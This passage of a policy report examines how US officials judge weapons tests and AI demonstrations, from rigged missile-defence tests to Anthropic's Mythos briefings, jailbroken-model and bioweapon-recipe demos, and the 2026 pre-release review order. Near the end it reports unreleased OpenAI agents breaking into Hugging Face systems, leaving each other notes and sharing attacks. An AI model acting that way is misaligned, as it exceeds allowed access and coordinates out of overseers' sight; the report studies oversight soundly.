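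GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) rejected the central accusation, finding that the two objects had collided and that the interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided it. The Army's missile defence newsletter, The Eagle, later quoted the investigators as saying that the interceptor had no receiver for the beacon's signal (*The Homing Overlay Experiment*, 2007).

But in 1983 the Army had arranged to make near misses look like hits, so that the Soviet Union would overestimate American missile defences. Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994) reports that the target carried explosives that could destroy it even if the interceptor missed. The interceptor missed by too much for an explosion to fool anyone. GAO's summary says the deception plan covered the first two flights and ended before the third, while the newspaper's account of the same investigation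 suggests that it lasted through the third.

For the successful flight, officials had also made the target easier for the infrared sensor to detect. They did not tell Congress about the deception plan or the brighter target. GAO considered the change reasonable, given the doubts about the sensor, and concluded that the department had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance. Pryor was unconvinced and saw the change as part of a pattern of deception.

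GAO and Pryor were partly judging different things. An engineer testing whether a collision is possible at all can reasonably start with an easy target, but a senator deciding whether to pay for a national shield needs to know that the target was easy, because a Soviet warhead would be harder to hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* quotes one of the former officials as saying, "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions." That remark is plausible even though GAO rejected the story about the beacon.

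One hit in four flights would be consistent with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. That range assumes every flight tested the same system, but the engineers were learning from each miss. The hit showed that the method could work, but not how often the interceptor would hit a warhead whose owner was trying to hide it. The Army later developed the method into part of the country's deployed missile defences.

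That problem continued after the Cold War. The deployed system has to distinguish a warhead from the objects around it, partly by comparing them with stored predictions of how each should look. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a campaign group critical of the programme, argues that a test proves little about a real attack when the testers supply those predictions in advance, since an enemy may not provide that information.

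Officials can also overstate a test by claiming more than it measured. In 1992 GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* found that officials had inaccurately described some results of four of seven missile-defence tests. In one, an interceptor met the goals of its test plan, but officials wrongly added that it had told the target apart from other objects. Officials disputed most of these findings, according to Aviation Week (1992). A written pass mark helps with such disputes only if the audience can read it.

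### A simulated dogfight and a real flight

Two showings of AI pilots, four years apart, gave American officials very different kinds of evidence.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams had built programs to fly simulated F-16 fighters in close combat, using only guns. DARPA set the format beforehand. On the first day the programs fought opponents written by Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, on the second they fought each other, and on the third the best four competed in a knockout round. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five fights. DARPA streamed the contest, so viewers could see failures as well as successes.

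Five wins out of five make it likely that Heron's program was the better fighter in that match-up, although a program that won only 55 per cent of such fights would win five in a row about one time in 20. The fights also involved only one human, who wore a virtual-reality headset instead of sitting in a moving aircraft.

The rules favoured the machine in ways that outsiders could identify and argue about. The program received exact information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to get from imperfect sensors. It also took head-on gun shots that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision, which is harmless in a simulation. AlphaDogfight therefore showed that software could beat a skilled pilot at a narrow and favourable version of air combat, and it gave researchers a good reason to try the idea in a real aircraft.

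The X-62A is a modified F-16 that AI software can fly while a safety pilot stays ready to take over. DARPA and the Air Force reported 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, but did not publish who won. Even if all 21 flights had gone perfectly, the failure rate per flight could still have been as high as 13 per cent. The engineers also changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the testing, so the flights did not test a single fixed system.

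On 2 May 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A for about an hour, with a safety pilot aboard. The software flew the aircraft at more than 550 miles per hour and made hard turns close to a crewed F-16. The Associated Press, one of two news organisations allowed to watch, reported that neither man touched the controls.

The flight showed that the software could control a real jet through demanding manoeuvres with people on board. It also showed that the Air Force was confident enough in its safety arrangements to risk its own Secretary, but that confidence rested on the safety pilot, the planned route and months of preparation as well as the software. The public accounts don't give a score for the mock combat or list the situations in which the software would have struggled.

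Kendall told reporters that he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. He had access to classified results that may have supported him, and he was already planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed aircraft. The flight itself was weak evidence that the AI could be trusted with that decision. Deciding to fire requires telling an enemy from a friend or an airliner, often with poor information, and an hour of skilful flying against a known partner doesn't test that ability.

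## Demonstrations by AI companies to officials

Journalists from two news organisations watched Secretary Kendall's flight. AI companies usually show new models to officials without outside witnesses, and the public learns about it from unnamed sources, company statements and politicians who talk to reporters afterwards. The table lists what they have disclosed about seven cases.

| What and when | Presenter | Audience | Live? Hands-on? | What came next |
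|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Strawberry", summer 2024 | OpenAI | Unnamed national security officials | Demonstration, format not reported | OpenAI released a model based on it that September |
| Mythos, March and April 2026 | Anthropic | Senior officials at several agencies and the White House | Neither reported | Talks about access; work on an executive order |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, 21 April 2026 | OpenAI | About 50 federal cyber staff | Demonstration; hands-on use not reported | Agencies could apply for access |
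| "Jailbroken" models, 22 April 2026 | A Department of Homeland Security research centre | Members of the House of Representatives | Live and hands-on | Members called for guardrails |
| New cyber models, 23 April 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | House Homeland Security Committee staff | Neither reported | A live showing for members in May |
| Mythos, 13 May 2026 | Anthropic | Members of the same committee | Live; hands-on use not reported | Calls to give more agencies access |
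| Biological weapons app, by early 2026 | CivAI, a non-profit | Lawmakers' offices, committees and security officials | Apparently live; hands-on use not reported | No known policy change |

### Strawberry in 2024

Strawberry was OpenAI's code name for a technique that made its models better at multi-step problems, such as those in mathematics. In August 2024, The Information's *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds and Uses It to Develop ‘Orion’* reported that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's team had demonstrated the technique to American national security officials that summer. The source was one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the meetings. The public still doesn't know which agencies attended or what the model did at the meetings.

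In *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*, McKay connected the demonstration with OpenAI's promise that month to give the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, early access to its next major model. The promise was more useful to the government than the demonstration because the institute could run its own tests. It is unclear whether either led to the other.

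### Anthropic's briefings on Mythos

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that its unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and offered it to about 40 organisations. In Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, a company official said that Anthropic had briefed senior people across the government on how the model could help both attackers and defenders. Those briefed included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies, power companies, banks and others protect their networks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed the following week that the company had briefed the administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump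 admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

It is unclear whether officials at these first meetings saw the model at work, looked at slides or just listened.

On 17 April, Anthropic's Dario Amodei met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They discussed cybersecurity and how they might work together, and the White House called it an "introductory meeting". Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that the Treasury and other agencies also wanted access to the model.

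Anthropic briefed CISA on the danger of Mythos, but Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency could not use the model, although some other agencies could. CISA's staff therefore had no way to try it on the networks they defend. By mid-May they reportedly still had no access, or at least not full access.

In the best-documented demonstration, on 13 May, Anthropic ran Mythos live for members of the House Homeland Security Committee in a closed briefing. CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* names the presenters as Logan Graham, from the team that looks for dangers in Anthropic's own models, and Josh Tilstra, from its national security policy team. According to a committee aide cited in Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), members watched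 the model find software vulnerabilities and reason through them.

Representative Lou Correa said more bluntly that the presenters had used Mythos to demonstrate "how to break into my bank account", as Nickel and Miller (2026) reported in *House Homeland gets live demonstration of Anthropic’s Mythos model*. His description doesn't make clear what Mythos did. It could have broken into a working copy of a real bank's system, or into a mock bank that Anthropic had built for the purpose. It could also have pointed out a flaw in some code while a presenter explained what a thief might do next. Breaking into a copy of a real bank's system would be alarming, while finding a flaw and explaining how a thief might use it is routine work for a competent security consultant.

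The members still came away with firm views. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, wanted CISA to have Mythos as a defensive tool and worried that China might be only six to 12 months behind. Attendees said the members asked about China, computing power, government access and Anthropic's legal fight with the Defense Department. None of the attendees mentioned anyone asking how Anthropic had set up the demonstration.

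### OpenAI's event and the staff briefings

According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for cybersecurity work, in Washington on 21 April to about 50 people who defend federal networks, most of whom oversee day-to-day cyber work. They are much harder to impress with a demonstration on an easy target than members of Congress are.

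The event was also a sales pitch. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the audience that the company's plan for releasing the model would reach more organisations, such as local water utilities, than a tightly restricted release would. OpenAI was offering one version widely with strong safeguards and a more permissive one to approved defenders. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. The company also began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) so that they could sign up.

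This case sets a better example than most of the others because it included a way to get access to the model. A network defender who doubted the demonstration could apply for access, run the model on familiar systems and see how much of its output was useful. But this works only if the agency actually does the testing, and the company decides who passes the vetting.

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that both covered the implications for critical infrastructure, as well as a White House accusation that China was copying American models. OpenAI said it had also briefed other committees and the White House that week. Separate sessions protect each company's secrets, but they also keep each company from hearing and correcting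 what its rival tells the staff.

### Showings by people with nothing to sell

Some demonstrations came from outside the companies. Bloomberg's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box onto the White House grounds. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. The demonstration showed that he could obtain the ingredients, but not that someone without his training could have assembled them.

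CivAI is a non-profit that demonstrates AI dangers. Its founders had already presented to staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, state lawmakers and police, according to Pluribus News, when one of them, Lucas Hansen, showed a journalist an app late in 2025. The app got two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to produce what looked like step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax, and users could click a button to have any step explained. CivAI gave about two dozen private showings in Washington, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*.

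The journalist, who is not a biologist, could not tell whether the recipes would work. Siddharth Hiregowdara, another founder, said independent biologists and virologists had reviewed the output and found the steps "by and large correct". He also said the models could supply details such as which DNA sequences to order and the catalogue numbers of laboratory equipment.

The only published expert confirmation comes from CivAI. TIME does not name or number the reviewers, and no laboratory is known to have followed the instructions. Google said it could not verify the findings because it had been unable to review the research. Anthropic had run trials in which outside experts judged how far its models could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the company's threshold for danger. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but its trials at least addressed the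 right question, since correct instructions can still be useless to someone who can't keep a cell culture alive.

Alex Sanderford, who runs trust and safety policy at Anthropic, made the same argument about other experts' tests of chatbots, saying that plausible text is very different from what a person would need to act. But Futurism, which relays his remark, also cites a 2025 RAND Corporation report that found models released in 2024 could meaningfully help laymen develop biological weapons. CivAI's demonstration is fair evidence that safeguards on those older models were easy to get around, but weaker evidence of how much danger resulted.

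The founders also describe a meeting with senior congressional staff who worked on national security. The demonstration shocked the staff. Two weeks earlier, lobbyists from a major AI company had told them that its guardrails prevented this sort of behaviour. The lobbyists may have been talking about newer models, whose safeguards the companies had tightened. Even so, the staff had been relying on the word of one interested party until they met the founders, who had the opposite interest.

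The Department of Homeland Security's counterterrorism research centre, NCITE, let its audience participate the most. On 22 April it invited House members to type questions into models without safeguards, including some that were "abliterated", meaning that someone had disabled the part that makes them refuse. Garbarino asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, as Nickel (2026) reported in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*.

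Because Garbarino chose the question, he could be fairly confident that nobody had rehearsed the answer. But the centre concealed the models' names, so members could not tell whether they were seeing a leading system or a weak one. Representative Gabe Evans said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but any chatbot without safeguards will answer that question, even if it gets the physics wrong. The published accounts also did not compare the answers with what a determined person could find through a search engine.

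### From Mythos to the executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on voluntary early access to models, about nine weeks after Anthropic's private warnings became public. Good evidence supports part of the link between the warnings and the order.

*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of cause. It reports that a White House briefing on the latest models helped spark Vice President JD Vance's concern. On a call in April, he then told the heads of the biggest AI companies that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. According to this account, which relies on people familiar with the matter, the call set the administration's response in motion.

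The date of the call is uncertain, and it affects how much weight the private briefing deserves. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report of a call a week before the release, with a slightly different list of executives. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts Vance's call roughly two weeks after the release, in the same week as news that outsiders had got into Mythos. There may have been two calls. If Vance was already alarmed before the announcement, he must have been reacting to private information. By late April he could also have been reacting to the headlines, his colleagues and the banks. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, had called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting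 about Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on the record that the White House was studying a possible order under which models that create vulnerabilities would have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) linked the plan to models like Mythos. Hassett's colleagues quickly disowned the drug comparison, and he later said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

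The order had other causes besides Mythos. Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release*, summarising the New York Times, calls Mythos the immediate catalyst but also mentions public anxiety about jobs and energy costs, and officials' fear of the political fallout from a major attack. Mythos also explains the timing of the order better than the ideas in it. In Axios's *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), a source says a related plan, for the Pentagon to test AI before government bodies used it, was under way before Mythos came out. CAISI was also already testing unreleased models by agreement.

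The live demonstration on 13 May can't have started the process, because news of a possible order had come out more than a week earlier. There is also no sign that the demonstration influenced the order's text.

Mythos had even less influence on the final terms. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying in. David Sacks, an outside adviser and Trump's former AI chief, had phoned the president that morning, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). The leaked draft gave the government 90 days with a model. The version Trump signed on 2 June gave it 30 but was otherwise much the same. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the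 scheme voluntary, although the scheme was already voluntary in the leaked draft.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that the order stems from Mythos but that concern about the model did very little to change the administration's approach. That seems right. Anthropic's disclosures brought the subject to the president's attention, but lobbying then had more effect on what he signed than anything officials had learned about the model.

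### Seller, regulated company and witness

When Anthropic briefed the White House in April, it was fighting a government ban and hoping to supply agencies again. It was also likely to be subject to any new rules, and it knew far more about Mythos than the officials it was briefing. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans for the order. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI indicated they favoured the voluntary review.

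In *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026), an administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and said, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government." The official added that the approach was working. Before the end of April, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies use Mythos despite the supply-chain designation, according to *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (Axios, 2026). Trump had accused the company in February of endangering American lives, but after Amodei's visit he said it was "shaping up".

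Altman suggested that his rival was using "fear-based marketing". He said this the same week OpenAI was showing its own cyber model to federal staff.

Anthropic's warning about Mythos may be true even though it benefits the company. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find 271 flaws and fixed them. Britain's AI Security Institute found the model more capable than its predecessors, with a 73 per cent success rate on difficult tasks that no AI could complete until the previous year. But the institute's test networks lacked the active defences that many real targets have, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026) points out. The outside evidence supports Anthropic's main claim about what Mythos can do, but does not establish how large the real-world threat is. Clark said publicly that Mythos was not a "special model",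 according to Fortune (2026), which suggests that the company was not only trying to create a sensation.

The audience at a demonstration can lack important people even when no one has picked it unfairly. The committee's senior Democrat and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee missed the May demonstration, at least two of them because of other commitments, and had to rely on colleagues or staff to describe it. Rivals and sceptics weren't there to ask whether an older or cheaper model could have found the same flaw.

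Secrecy makes it hard to correct mistakes. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA had confirmed that Mythos found weaknesses in nearly all classified systems within hours during a controlled exercise. Officials later clarified that the model had found the flaws quickly but had not exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Finding flaws and exploiting them are very different abilities, and the public can't check either account.

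Frazier and Rozenshtein worry about what happens when the government has no settled process. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who calls access through back channels "opaque and essentially lawless". When access works this way, an official's view of AI depends heavily on who gets a meeting.

### Why companies warn officials in private

The best argument for private warnings is that defenders need a head start. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic alerted the government at least a month before announcing Mythos. According to Cyber Daily, 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities that the model had found were still unpatched at the time of the announcement. Publishing the details would have given attackers a list of targets, and inviting sceptics to a briefing would have increased the chance of a leak.

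The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but not to hide how many attempts the model needed, what defences it faced or who chose the targets. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a demonstration took 30 tries.

Watching a demonstration doesn't fix vulnerabilities by itself. Mozilla could repair Firefox because its engineers had the model and almost 100 of them put other work aside. Officials can pass a warning on, as Bessent and Powell did with the banks, but the civilian agency best placed to warn water plants and hospitals had no access to Mythos. Some security experts and open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release it to everyone, so that small software projects could defend themselves too. A limited release seems the better choice, because a public one would have given criminals the model on the same day, but the same reasoning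 supports giving more defenders access sooner.

### Rules for the next showing

Officials could fix many of these problems without a new law, because they decide which meetings to attend and on what terms.

Officials should start by choosing the tasks themselves. The House members who typed their own questions into NCITE's models could rule out a rehearsed answer, while the members who watched Mythos apparently saw what Anthropic had prepared. For a cyber model, an agency could bring a copy of its own software and run the test on an isolated machine. Biology is harder because a direct test could produce a working weapon recipe. A government scientist could instead set a harmless task that needs similar laboratory skills.

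At least one technical expert at each demonstration should work for neither the presenter nor an office that hopes to buy the product. The journalist who saw CivAI's app could not judge the biology, and most congressional staff would have the same trouble. Someone from CAISI or a national laboratory could have asked Anthropic whether the bank in its demonstration was real.

Presenters should disclose how many of their attempts failed, including those in rehearsal. No public account of the seven cases gives this number for the tasks demonstrated. Officials need it, along with the cost of each success, to estimate how many criminals could afford to reproduce the result.

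Someone should keep a written record of each demonstration. More than two years after the Strawberry meetings, outsiders still have only one anonymous source for whether they happened. A single page could record the date, the people present, the version of the model, whether it ran live, and each task with its result. It should also state what the presenter wants from the government at the time, such as a contract, access to officials or a particular rule. Agencies could publish the parts that are not secret and give the rest to the congressional committees that oversee them. Members who missed the session could then read what happened, and a senator repeating a secret result would have the exact wording.

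Lastly, another team should repeat the main result before officials base a lasting rule or a large purchase on it. CivAI chose its own reviewers, and CISA received a briefing but had no means to test what it heard. The second team needs proper access to the model and should not rely on the presenter to supply its tasks. CAISI would be an obvious candidate, but it needs permission to speak. According to Axios, its staff received an unexplained order in May to take down a web page about its new testing agreements.

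Urgent warnings don't have to wait for all this. Bessent was right to alert the banks before anyone had repeated Anthropic's results, because checking their defences would have done the banks little harm even if the warning was exaggerated. A permanent licensing scheme would have needed the results to be repeated first. For a small group like CivAI, giving a demonstration on a laptop to a legislator's staff, a one-page record and a phone call to a government biologist would probably be enough.

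## How the United States reviews models before release

The federal government has two ways to examine a frontier model before its public release, both voluntary for the developer. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with individual developers. Executive Order 14409 added the second programme in 2026, centred on the NSA and a secret test of models' hacking ability.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

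OpenAI and Anthropic signed the earliest agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum let the institute receive major new models before and after public release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

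Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Testers get versions of the models with reduced safeguards and can work in classified facilities. They need those facilities for some questions, such as whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, because they can't type secret details into a company's website.

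Specialists from other agencies take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health among the taskforce's members, and cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the subjects of the tests. The NSA therefore had a way to access unreleased models before Trump signed the executive order.

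CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 may include tests done after release, which the agreements also cover, so officials may have checked fewer than 40 models before release. CAISI did not break the number down. Neither announcement gives a minimum testing period or defines a "major" new model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and left out some frontier developers.

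### One model's path through the executive order

Suppose an American company has nearly finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. It plans to give the model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March 2027. Under section 3 of the order, as the White House published it, the process would go like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, have already built a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold.
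2. The company asks the government whether its model is a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access from 30 January, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The company and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who will get early access. These partners receive the model on 1 March.
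5. The company releases the model to everyone else when it likes.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. If the banks and power companies get the model a month before the public, the government will have seen it about two months before public release. The 30 days are also a maximum. A company that handed its model over on 27 February would still be within the order's terms, and the order gives officials no power to extend the period.

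They can't block the release either. Section 3(c) rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute. If the NSA found something alarming on 20 February, it could warn the company, ask it to wait, and prepare defences. To do more, the government would have to use other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models in June.

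Early access can still be useful without the power to block a release, because a model that helps attackers find software flaws also helps defenders find them. Section 2 of the order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to look for software flaws, confirm them and coordinate patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It is unclear how much of this agencies can do in a month.

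Because the benchmark measures only cyber ability, the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Officials would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to examine such a model.

### How 90 days became 30

The draft executive order that Trump declined to sign on 21 May gave the government up to 90 days. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft in full. The only substantive change officials later made to its section on frontier models was to the number of days.

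Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks spoke to the president shortly before he called off the signing. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might become compulsory. An unnamed industry source worried that a company that had given its model to the US government for 90 days might be unable to share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

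Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had also urged Trump to sign, and a source told Axios that some people involved in the talks wanted to make the review mandatory. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which also relies on unnamed officials, credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles with reviving the order, helped by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it could not put the matter off forever. Trump approved the 30-day version after a meeting on 1 June, which Sacks joined by phone.

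Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply "without delaying new model releases", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. If a company spends the last 30 days before a release on its own final tests, the government can review the model at the same time without delaying the release. A 90-day review of the same finished model would delay the release by 60 days.

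That is a good argument in a voluntary system, since a company will find it harder to refuse a review that doesn't burden it. But the argument is about how much delay companies would tolerate, and the published accounts of the negotiation don't mention anyone working out how long a thorough test takes.

### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the White House declared the framework final on 3 August. The next day, officials took company representatives through the final document but did not let them scan or photograph it, sources told Axios. The companies are therefore largely working from memory.

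The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Most of what the public knows about it comes from reporters' unnamed sources.

| Reported feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| Taking part is voluntary, and access lasts up to 30 days | The published executive order |
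| The framework is unclassified, but the White House won't circulate it widely | An unnamed White House official, giving the official position |
| It covers closed models only, and does not restrict open models after release | Unnamed sources |
| A covered model must be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the framework defines neither term clearly | Unnamed sources |
| Companies should submit versions as close to release as possible | Unnamed sources |
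| The models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | Unnamed sources |
| "Employees" have limited access during the review | Unnamed sources, who do not make clear whose employees |
| Officials from several agencies share the review | Unnamed sources |
| Companies have no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before release | Unnamed sources |

The limit on employees could be one of the most or least important items in the table, depending on whose employees it covers. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes it to mean that a company would have to restrict its own staff's use of a new model while the government examined it. That would constrain developers, who use their best models to write code and do research. But the original Axios report mentions the limit alongside secure storage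 and access logs, so it may only restrict which government employees can handle a company's property. Outsiders can't tell which interpretation is correct without seeing the text.

The secure storage is meant to prevent theft. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber threat information in federal systems would give hackers a new target. A stolen copy of a covered model would be especially valuable if it lacked safeguards.

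Asking for a nearly finished version also makes sense, because an early one may behave quite differently from the product customers receive. But reviewers may then find a serious problem only a few weeks before launch, when the company has already told customers and investors what to expect. The order refers to models "under development", so officials could have asked to see them earlier.

The vague definition is harder to defend. One source summarised it for Axios as the government telling industry, "you know what I mean". If "state of the art" means close to the best model available, the category moves as the best model improves. A model released next year with the same hacking ability as one that officials reviewed this year might not count as state of the art. That is partly reasonable, because attackers could already use the older model, but a fixed threshold of cyber ability would treat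 both models alike.

### Who takes part

In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reported that he did not name the companies his agency was talking to, the models it was using or any developer that had provided an unreleased system.

"Access" here could mean that the NSA uses a model through the company's own service, installs a copy on a government network, or receives an unreleased version for testing. Ordinary customers can also use the company's service, so Kosiba's remarks don't establish that any company had handed over a model under the new framework. It is unclear whether any has done so since.

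The closest thing to a list of participants comes from the August meeting. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants in the process, and Nolan reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House said it was also talking to "many more" companies. xAI has an agreement with CAISI but is not among the six, possibly just because the list is incomplete.

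The NSA has a duty to judge these models and also has its own uses for them. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was trying Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. People who break into networks for a living are probably the best judges of whether a model can do it. But they may also want quick and continued access to the model, and the director has to weigh both interests in making the decision.

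Members of Congress disagree about how much of the reviewing intelligence agencies should do. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thinks it would be "insane" for the agencies to lack early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he also wants a role for the Commerce Department, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants the reviews led by a civilian agency whose work outsiders can see and question.

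### Open-weight models

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, although review before release matters more for them than for closed models. A company that finds a serious problem in a closed model after release can change the model or switch it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

The framework makes little difference for Chinese models. Moonshot and Alibaba make some of the best open models, and they have no reason to submit them to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer, a technology lobbyist, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for these models. US agencies can download and test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only once attackers can do the same.

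The exclusion is much harder to justify for open models from American companies, which could volunteer for review. Nolan found that companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models as "government-approved". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thinks the exclusion could instead help Chinese open-source companies.

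The executive order does not exclude open models, so officials must have narrowed the programme when they wrote the framework. They could let an American developer submit an open model on the same voluntary terms and still promise not to restrict it after release. The developer would then learn about any dangerous ability in time to address it.

### Models that stay inside the company

The government's period of access depends on a planned release. If a company uses a model only for its own research, there may be no release date, and the framework gives officials no clear occasion to see the model.

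A model can cause trouble outside the company that built it even before it is released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident involved an unreleased model. Nolan relays an account of a conference talk in which OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with security tests started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later shared partly working attacks and divided up the work. A review in the last month before launch would be badly timed to catch such behaviour.

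CAISI has tested models that remained unreleased, so its agreements may partly fill the gap, but it has not disclosed whether any were meant only for internal use. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for developers responding to incidents during training and testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists notifying the government among the recommended steps.

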